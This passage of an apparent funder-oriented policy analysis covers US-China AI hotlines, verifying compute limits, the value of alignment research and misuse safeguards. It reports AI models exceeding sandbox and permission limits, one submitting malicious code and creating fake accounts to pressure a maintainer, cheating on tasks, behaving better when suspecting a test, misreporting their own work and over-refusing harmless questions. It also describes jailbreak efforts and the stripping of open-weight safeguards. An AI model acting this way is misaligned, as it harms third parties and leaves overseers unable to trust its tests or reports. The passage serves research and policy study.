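The United States has tried to build the same kind of link with China since the 1990s. The two governments announced a presidential phone line in 1998, agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008, and added a cybercrime hotline in 2016. Freeman and McFarland describe two crises in which Chinese officials were slow to respond to American ones. After the United States accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001, the foreign ministry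 took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador.

The clearest failure came in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the defence link, which American officials thought existed for this kind of event. Wei refused the call, and his ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

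Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations for China's reluctance to use crisis lines. Many Chinese officials think the lines make it safer for American forces to operate near China, when Beijing would rather they left. Chinese strategists also treat a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, and reassuring the other side would waste that chance. Nobody below the top leadership can safely talk to Americans until the leaders have agreed on a position, which may take days.

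The line worked in autumn 2020, when China feared that President Trump would start a military crisis before the election and General Mark Milley used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Track-two participants had helped by telling the Pentagon about China's fears beforehand. The line probably worked then, unlike in 2023, because China was frightened and wanted the information.

This gives some reason for hope about AI incidents that begin in the United States, because Beijing would want to know what was attacking its water plants. It is less encouraging about incidents that begin in China, because Chinese officials would have to volunteer embarrassing news quickly in a system that punishes those who speak before their leaders do.

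### How strong the evidence is

There is little systematic research on whether hotlines work. Simon and Simon, who studied how Carter and Brezhnev used theirs, call the scholarly literature scant and say most of it describes or recommends hotlines. Founders Pledge, the charity where Clare built his model, wants funders to pay for more rigorous studies before they invest in making hotlines more resilient, and thinks setting up new ones probably has low marginal value.

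The best statistical evidence comes from many international crises, in which outsiders who mediated or kept lines of communication open did the most to prevent escalation. This finding doesn't apply directly to a line between Washington and Beijing, because no outsider is involved.

There is better evidence for the naval agreement than for any hotline, because people counted incidents before and after it. But there was no comparison group, and the two navies might have behaved better anyway during the détente of the 1970s. Crisis Group, which works on preventing wars, thinks the US-China channels and defence talks have contributed to stability, and notes that the relationship has had no major incident since 2001. But neither country wanted a war in those years, which could also explain this. Overall, the record modestly supports regular meetings between specialists about a practical problem,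 with much less support for hotlines that nobody uses between crises.

The naval model may not fit China either. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* summarises an argument that the Americans and Soviets both wanted free access to the oceans, while the United States and China disagree about the law of the sea. AI might be easier in this respect, because neither government claims a right to let its AI systems run out of control.

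### What people have proposed for AI

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested adapting the naval agreement to set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other. They also suggested standards for testing military AI and limits on its use in nuclear forces. Sarah Shoker and colleagues covered more than weapons in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a workshop run by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Their list includes hotlines, sharing incident information, published descriptions of models, and joint exercises in which testers try to make a system fail.

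Later proposals include advance notice of large training runs. States already warn each other of missile tests, because a missile on radar can look like the start of a war. A training run doesn't look like an attack, and a rival may not notice it at all, so notice of a run would mainly tell each government how fast the other is progressing. That could reassure a government or alarm it. It might also speed up the race, which is one way that trying to ease rivalry could do harm.

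Shared testing methods, which Bessent expected the new dialogue to cover, are the most immediately useful item on the list. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes that both countries test any AI that advises on nuclear, military or crisis decisions before using it, checking for faults such as a bias towards escalation. They could do this without exchanging model weights or military secrets.

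Experiments suggest that language models do tend to escalate conflicts. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in a simulated conflict. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. A 2025 experiment on 12 newer models found similar problems, which stronger reasoning didn't remove. Both experiments were simulations with off-the-shelf models, so they don't show how a system that an army has trained and tested would behave. But the results give each side a selfish reason to test its own systems, which makes the proposal more likely to last through a dispute between them.

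Rules for nuclear command could go further than the Lima statement by covering AI that gives warnings or advice, but neither side could easily check the other's compliance. Pledges on military AI in general have the same problem. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) points out that even parallel promises are hard to verify and enforce. It also notes that Beijing had declined to sign an American declaration on responsible military AI supported by more than 50 governments.

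### What an incident channel must settle

As late as November 17, public statements didn't say who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The American proposal in September covered AI incidents "that could threaten national security", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). An official could interpret that phrase to mean almost anything. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh suggest a narrower trigger, a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. It might also exclude this year's attacks by OpenAI's swarm of agents, unless the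 damage was large. A Chinese company among the targets would certainly still want a warning.

Elmgren and Koh would also leave out clearly hostile acts by a state. That makes agreement easier, since no government will report its own cyberattacks. But in the first hours of an incident, the victim often can't tell an accident from an attack, and a government that had launched an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. The two sides would need to exchange technical details that are hard to fake, such as logs and the addresses of affected servers, though even those wouldn't settle every case.

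A government can only pass on what it knows, so each country also needs rules that make companies report incidents to their own government. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority when an event meets defined criteria, from the looser, continuous exchange of useful information. Elmgren and Koh admit that formal reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start the channel anyway because waiting for mature systems could take too long.

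The existing defence link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, which makes it useless when software is spreading by the minute. Elmgren and Koh would rather have civilian agencies run the link, because quarrels tend to disrupt military channels first. They suggest the State Department, with technical help from CAISI, for the United States, and the foreign ministry, with the Cyberspace Administration, for China. Bessent's Treasury leads the talks, so this plan would require a handover to the State Department, which nobody has announced.

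Text messages might reduce the delay in Beijing. Freeman and McFarland cite Christian Ruhl's proposal for a text-based line on which an official could acknowledge receipt without replying. A junior officer could then confirm that the warning had arrived while the leaders decided what to say. This wouldn't resolve a crisis, but it would be better than getting no answer, as happened in 2023.

After the alert, the side where the incident began should say what it is doing to stop the system, and the other side should say what it is seeing. Later, experts from both countries could review the case. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would conduct these reviews, agree on definitions, and exchange information between incidents. Their model is the regular US-China military talks on maritime safety, which began in 1998. China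 cancelled those talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI body with the same weakness could be suspended for two years when it was most needed.

### From warnings to limits

Limits on AI development need verification, because neither side will take the other's word that it has slowed down. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe developers aren't on course to solve alignment in time, and they want a halt that could last decades.

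Their plan, which they present as one possible path, has six stages. In the first, the two presidents make joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries begin research on verification. The second adds secure channels between AI and cybersecurity officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems, and notice of large training runs. In the third, the governments negotiate limits and test ways to check how data centres use their chips. The agreement takes effect in the fourth, the world works on alignment and related problems in the fifth, and developers build superintelligence safely in the sixth. So far, the United States and China have carried out part of the first stage and announced part of the second.

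The plan sets strict limits. It bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The ban would cover a training run like the one for DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10^24 calculations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence with less computing power.

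Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement would require the United States to give up its lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. An agreement aimed at misalignment might therefore increase the risk of concentrated power, though Scher and colleagues think an unrestricted race would increase it more. As a last resort, the draft lets countries sabotage or even bomb a suspected superintelligence project. A mistaken suspicion could then start a war, which confidence-building measures are meant to prevent.

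Verified limits could bring a larger benefit than a hotline. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while if the two countries agreed to pause, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Amodei thinks roughly that much extra time could greatly reduce the danger. A longer pause would require nearly every country with advanced chips to take part.

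### What inspectors could check now

Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues say that a site with more than 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent, usually has a large footprint, its own electrical substation and a heat signature visible to satellites. An inspector inside such a building would recognise it immediately. Few companies make the chips, so their sales records could show where most of the chips went.

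Small hidden clusters are much harder to find. An H100 running at half its top speed can do about 10^15 calculations a second, so 16 of them would take two years to reach the plan's limit, but 1,000 would take 12 days. A thousand H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, no more than a large office building. The paper estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so hiding 1% of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, would be enough to break the ban.

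A looser limit would be easier to verify. If the limit were 10^27 calculations, 1,000 hidden chips would need more than 30 years to reach it. Reaching it in four months would take about 100,000 chips, and satellite images would probably show the building that housed them. Scher and colleagues prefer the low limit because nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous, and because the amount needed to reach a given ability falls by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 calculations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. Governments may therefore have to choose between a limit they can verify and one that stays safe for long.

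After finding a data centre, inspectors would probably still need continuous physical access to tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Chips that report their own use could make inspections less intrusive, but the technology is at an early stage, and today's chips are probably not secure against a determined government. Verifying the research ban would depend on interviews, spies and whistleblowers. This might work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but a government could make it very difficult by controlling its researchers' travel and telephones.

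Nobody can yet verify that a model is safe. Inspectors enforcing a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no such test. Researchers who study the inside of models can't yet show harmful tendencies with evidence that experts would generally accept. An agreement could therefore limit the size of training runs well before it could require that the resulting models be aligned.

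The paper acknowledges that neither government currently wants limits like these. The naval agreement took 18 days to negotiate, whereas engineers will need years to develop chips that can prove how someone has used them. A funder who expects a crisis to change minds in Washington and Beijing could reasonably pay for prototypes now, and should prefer them to another proposal for a hotline. If no crisis comes, or the presidents respond to one by racing harder, most of that money will have bought only better protection against smuggling.

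## Technical alignment work: what more effort buys

Alignment researchers are trying to develop the tests that inspectors would need to tell whether a model is safe, and to build models that would pass them. A funder needs to know how much of the misalignment risk another grant would remove (d_i in the inequality) and how much of that gain would reach the models people use.

### Training, testing and looking inside

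Much alignment work is training. A developer who catches a coding agent rewriting its tests can score those attempts as failures and keep training the model until it stops.

Other researchers test finished models. They might leave a password in a folder that the model has no permission to open, set a task that would be easier with the password, and count how often the model uses the password. AI now runs many such tests. Anthropic's automated audit of its first Mythos model, in April 2026, covered about 30 measures of behaviour over 2,300 sessions, according to *Overview*, a summary of the company's safety report.

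Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity while it works, which can reveal things that its behaviour doesn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report released with the model in June, describes how the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Its internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them. Clearer instructions won't do much to stop a model from breaking rules it already understands, though they might help if it has misunderstood them.

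### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach, and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. The rate fell in five months from 39% of scenarios with Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2, which was released in November, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The US-China talks on AI have produced no comparable measurable result.

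Models that exceed their permitted limits have already caused trouble outside the laboratory. In July the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did then, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no harm.

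AISI's researchers then rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why this had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

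Anthropic's tests had given little warning of this. At the June launch, Anthropic described the model's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. By September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The 3.1% result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of behaviour and comes from a developer whose earlier reassuring findings proved incomplete.

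### Models that suspect a test

In December AISI published results from its own tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* ("AI learns 'mental arithmetic' and can dodge monitoring?") that in 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it makes the fall to 3.1% harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and goes out of bounds in 1.6% of those, but does so in 39% of the rest, the same rate as Mythos 5. Its overall rate would be 3.1%, even though it hadn't improved when it didn't suspect a test.

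This calculation shows only what is possible given the figures. The 96% comes from a different test, and a model that considers whether it is under evaluation may decide that it isn't. Mythos 5 may also have suspected it was being tested, and that suspicion may have made its behaviour worse. In AISI's incident, the model used its belief that the people were simulated as an excuse for attacking them. Some of the 39% could therefore come from a model that treated the sandbox as a game.

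The best way to find out whether test awareness affects a model's behaviour is to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it acts differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this with a task that tempts a model to cheat, adding one line to the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The result is tentative, as it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, but it suggests that test awareness now changes behaviour a lot.

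Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside the model. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The rate for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without a better estimate, readers can't correct the other results for this effect.

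Some of the improvement is probably real. Opus 5.5, released in September, left the weakened sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although test awareness affected Opus 5.5's choices less often. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the extra line. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because of test awareness.

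### Will it hold for stronger models?

People who think alignment progress is measurable and steady can cite several findings. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, one of its smaller models, improved on its predecessor on most alignment measures, and that its more capable recent models did better still. After four incidents in which its models got into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and reported finding no others as severe (Anthropic 2026, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticises the company's safety decisions, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

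On this view, alignment is an engineering problem like aviation safety. When a model misbehaves, investigators work out why, and the next model misbehaves in that way less often. Progress hasn't been perfectly steady, since Mythos 5 did slightly worse on Anthropic's tests than the Mythos model released two months earlier. But it has been fast, and researchers can see the failures.

The opposing view is that tests of today's models can't predict the behavior of much stronger ones. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* accepts part of this. It argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models. But it lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

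Aviation is also a poor comparison in one respect, because an AI model may behave better when it detects a test, whereas an aircraft can't. More capable models may be better at recognising tests, so the tests could become less informative as the stakes rise. Monitoring models in use is a second line of defence, but AISI's testing indicates that this is getting harder too. "Alignment is not solved", according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

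A lower rate of misbehaviour may not mean less danger. Anthropic called its April model the best-aligned it had released and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk, according to *Section 4a*, another summary of its safety report. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Companies also use each new model for more work. If a model misbehaves a thirteenth as often per task but does 13 times as many tasks, the number of incidents stays the same.

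The optimists have the better evidence about today's visible faults, which developers can clearly reduce. But r_i, the risk a funder wants to lower, is mostly about catastrophes caused by more capable systems. A 92% fall in sandbox violations removes less than 92% of that risk, and perhaps very little of it. The pessimists' case would weaken if tests of one model reliably predicted how the next would behave in real use. So far the record is poor, since Anthropic's June audit didn't predict the same model's behaviour in July.

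### What an outside researcher adds

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models obey. Customers won't keep paying for a coding agent that cheats, and a company whose model breaks into someone else's server has to explain the breach to the server's owner. Outside researchers working on the same faults have less computing power and less access to the models, and many people inside the companies are already doing the same work. Another grant for such outside research probably adds little.

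Companies have less commercial motive to work on alignment when a model only needs to look aligned. Buyers can't easily tell a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when observed, so a company gains less from finding out which it has. Bad news about a new model also reduces sales.

Outsiders have recently been most useful here. AISI's testing exposed the worst behaviour of Mythos 5. The experiment with the added line took a couple of days, and the complaint about Anthropic's missing estimate required only a careful reading of its safety report. These contributions took little effort, and they concern the question that most affects how to interpret the company's results.

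But AISI could run its test because it is a government institute and Anthropic let it use the model without the usual safeguards. A small charity may not get that access. Experiments cost money even with ordinary access, and peralice tested only one change because each measurement was expensive. A funder might therefore achieve more by paying for an existing tester's computing time than by adding a researcher who can't afford to run anything. Outside interpretability researchers also need the developer's permission to examine a closed model's internals.

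### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI already does some of this work. In the search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Human staff couldn't have read that many in any reasonable time. But an earlier, smaller search, also run by AI agents, missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident.

It is less clear how much AI speeds up the research itself. Mowshowitz reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described the model as far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since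 a factor of 1.9 is just short of a doubling.

METR's estimate covers AI development in general. If AI speeds up alignment research and the building of more capable models by the same factor, alignment researchers finish sooner but also have less time before those models arrive. They gain only if companies direct more of the AI labour to safety, or if alignment proves easier to automate than capabilities research.

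There is some reason to expect the reverse. Researchers building a more capable model get quick feedback because they can see whether it scores higher, whereas alignment researchers often don't know what a correct answer would look like. Current models also sometimes misreport their own work. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. A researcher who asked such a model whether its successor was safe would have to check the answer very carefully. Work on how to check AI-written research is a good candidate for outside funding now, since every later use of AI in alignment depends on it.

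### Getting every developer to use it

A good alignment method prevents accidents only at the companies that use it. Suppose a team of outside testers has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault that developers would otherwise miss, and fixing it everywhere would remove 1% of misalignment risk. Then d_i is one in 1,000, the value in the earlier invented comparison. But if five developers are equally dangerous and only one fixes the fault, the grant that funds the testers does a fifth as much good. A dialogue with a q of one in 10,000 would then match it at the same cost.

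How widely developers adopt a method depends partly on what it costs them. Some methods cost money only during training, while others add to the cost of every use. Monitoring adds to the cost of every use because developers typically have a second AI agent read the first one's actions and written reasoning, which takes computing power. If monitoring added 20% to a company's costs, or made its agent noticeably slower, a competitor could skip it and offer a cheaper or faster agent.

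More work can reduce the drawbacks of safety methods. Anthropic's filters against misuse blocked about 55% fewer requests in early tests of Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and the company considers them just as robust. Training a model not to cheat may even pay for itself, because customers prefer honest work. Companies will use methods like that without encouragement, but they will also tend to invent them without a grant. Outside money is most needed for methods that no company wants to fund, and companies won't want to use many of those either.

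The exceptions are the most promising things to fund. One is research that every developer would use but none would pay for alone, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it detects signs of a test. Another is measurement, because a regulator or large customer can demand test results even when the developer would rather not produce them.

Chinese developers may find the running costs especially hard to accept because American chip controls leave them with little computing power to spare for a second model to monitor the first. The controls, which are meant to protect the American lead, could therefore make Chinese models less safe, though they may also delay those models.

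Outsiders know far less about safety practice at Chinese companies than at Anthropic. China's official safety framework and testing institutes don't show whether DeepSeek or Moonshot counts how often its agents leave a sandbox, or whether either would delay a release because of the results. A company might endorse a framework and ignore it, or do careful safety work that it never publishes.

Without waiting for governments to reach an agreement, a funder could pay independent researchers to run the same tests on the leading Chinese open-weight models as on American ones, and to examine the Chinese models' internal activity. If the researchers published their tests along with the results, the Chinese developers could repeat the tests. Evidence that a fix works on their own models, at a price they can afford, would give those developers a reason to adopt it even if they don't trust Washington.

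## Misuse safeguards and measures against concentration of power

When a developer fixes a fault in an open-weight model, everyone who runs the model as released benefits. Safeguards against misuse are harder to share this way, because the person running the model may want to remove them.

### How developers try to stop misuse

In refusal training, a developer gives the model many dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, so anyone who finds a way around the refusals can access it. Developers therefore add filters, which are usually separate AI models. An input filter checks each request before the main model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. A company that runs its own model can also look for patterns of misuse across conversations and close the accounts of people who repeatedly seek dangerous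 help.

Developers can also keep knowledge that could be misused out of a model, for example by leaving papers about dangerous viruses out of its training data. The Frontier Model Forum calls this capability limitation. In a staged release, the developer lets a few trusted organisations use a new model before the public can, to give them time to prepare.

Other defences work outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order against known pathogen sequences and check who is buying. Software makers can patch flaws before attackers use them. Once a company has patched its server, a criminal can't exploit the old flaw, whether they use an American model, a Chinese one or none.

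### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI, the British institute that tested Mythos 5, checks safeguards by trying to defeat them. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. By December 2025, when AISI published its first report on trends in advanced AI, it had found one for every system it had tested.

The best safeguards became much harder to defeat. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the later model's. A novice would probably need far longer.

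Seven hours is still not much for a determined group, and one person who succeeds can tell others. Safeguards are also weaker in fields other than biology, where dangerous requests look more like ordinary ones. According to The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to defeat the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, from helping with hacking. OpenAI then updated them, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 AISI announced a way to automate the search for universal jailbreaks.

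AISI found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack, and that the effort a company put into its defences mattered most. This is encouraging, because it means that more work on safeguards usually produces better ones.

Strict safeguards needn't make a model useless to honest biologists. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity group SecureBio put 542 expert-written questions to 52 models. The share of dangerous questions that a model refused ranged from under 10% to almost all. Nearly every model answered nearly every harmless question, and the lowest scorer answered 75%. Most of the mistaken refusals involved questions close to a dangerous subject, so clearer definitions might prevent many of them.

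The test covers plain requests, so it doesn't show which models would withstand a jailbreak. Its results also go out of date quickly as models change. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began to refuse almost 30% more of the dangerous questions, while GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 began to refuse fewer. A funder who wants to know whether safeguards are improving should pay for repeated tests rather than rely on one good report.

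### 153 novices in a laboratory

A safeguard can prevent harm only if the model would have helped someone cause it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much AI helps in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Half the participants could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could also use the leading American models, without the usual safety filters.

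Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

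The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. So few people completed the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Using combined data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Perfect safeguards would have prevented 29% of successes (0.4 of every 1.4) if the true figure is 1.4, and about 62% if it is 2.6.

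AISI's findings are less reassuring. It reports that novices in its own laboratory studies could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But keen participants may both use the model more and work harder, so this pattern doesn't prove that the model caused their success. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use of AI didn't predict success.

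The trial suggests that safeguards on mid-2025 models prevented little biological harm by novices. It is much weaker evidence for relaxing safeguards today, because models have improved greatly and people have become better at using them. It also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who can tell when a model is wrong.

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, the DNA and the other materials. An attacker would have to obtain them, and DNA screening could stop the attack at that point, even if the attacker had used an open-weight model with no safeguards. Screening needs the cooperation of suppliers and regulators wherever companies make DNA, including China, because a customer whom one supplier turns away can try another country. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would provide only part of that cooperation.

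### More flaws found than fixed

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of a staged release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its first Mythos model to the public and instead gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in important software. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

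Fixing the flaws took much longer. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of those it reports to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. On the same date, the ledger listed 1,596 reports to 281 projects, and Anthropic knew of patches for only 97, according to a post on an Openwall security mailing list (2026). Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and found that only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers and that the ledger listed 202 as fixed. People have to check each finding before they report it, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to write and test the patch.

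The ledger understates what Glasswing achieved because it covers only open-source projects, leaving out whatever the partners fixed in their own products. Some maintainers may also have patched flaws without telling Anthropic, and attackers will never find some of the remaining flaws. But Anthropic agrees with VulnCheck that human review is now the main limit, so a funder who wants safer software should pay reviewers and maintainers before paying for another search for flaws.

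A staged release also depends on a company choosing to do it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls the Mythos release an "ad hoc success" that worked because one company chose to act responsibly. When Anthropic released Fable to the public two months later, officials who feared people would get around its safeguards had no established procedure and had to improvise. The same approach would probably achieve less in biology, because a software maker can issue a patch within days, while developing and producing a vaccine takes at least months.

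### When anyone can download the model

Glasswing gave defenders a head start of less than five months. On August 14 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, and said it would hold back the weights (the model's parameters) for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners could use the model until then. The weights went online on August 28, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, the model was slightly better than the leading American models at finding flaws but worse at writing attacks that use them.

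Z.ai had thus carried out a small staged release without any agreement between governments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Two weeks is a very short delay, though, given that few of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger are known to have been fixed by open-source maintainers in five months.

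Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple attacks got past the stronger safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic published the paper, competes with Z.ai and wants tighter controls on Chinese developers, so the comparison warrants some caution. But others have found the same weakness in other open-weight models. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and even the best open-weight model in SecureBio's test refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions.

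Z.ai could have worked harder on its safeguards, but nobody knows how to make them last in an open-weight model. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without filters, and the developer can't patch that copy, ban the user or take the model back. One possible remedy is to filter dangerous biology out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that this works better than earlier methods, which could rarely withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering also works on open-weight models of proteins, but that its effect may not survive further training. As GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains, an attacker who can find the missing data can train the model on it. Filtering therefore slows people down without stopping them, though it still helps against novices.

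The best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro.

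Safeguards on American models therefore mostly give defenders time, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". Suppose that defenders need 24 months to fix the flaws a new model can find, and that an equally capable open-weight model appears after five. Attackers then have 19 months to exploit whatever remains unfixed. If every developer of open-weight models agreed to wait another five months, that period would shrink to 14 months. If better-paid maintainers instead finished the repairs in 18 months, it would shrink to 13, without China's cooperation. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how faster repairs can shorten this period as much as a fairly ambitious international agreement, and a funder can start paying for repairs now.

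An agreement might still be worth having, especially for biology, where repairs are slow. Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. But Chinese developers win users by giving their models away, and developers elsewhere publish weights too, so the agreement would have to cover more than two countries.

Restricting open-weight models would also hurt defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the safeguards on American models made them refuse to help. Open weights also make it harder for a few people to keep the most powerful AI to themselves.

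### How AI could make a coup easier

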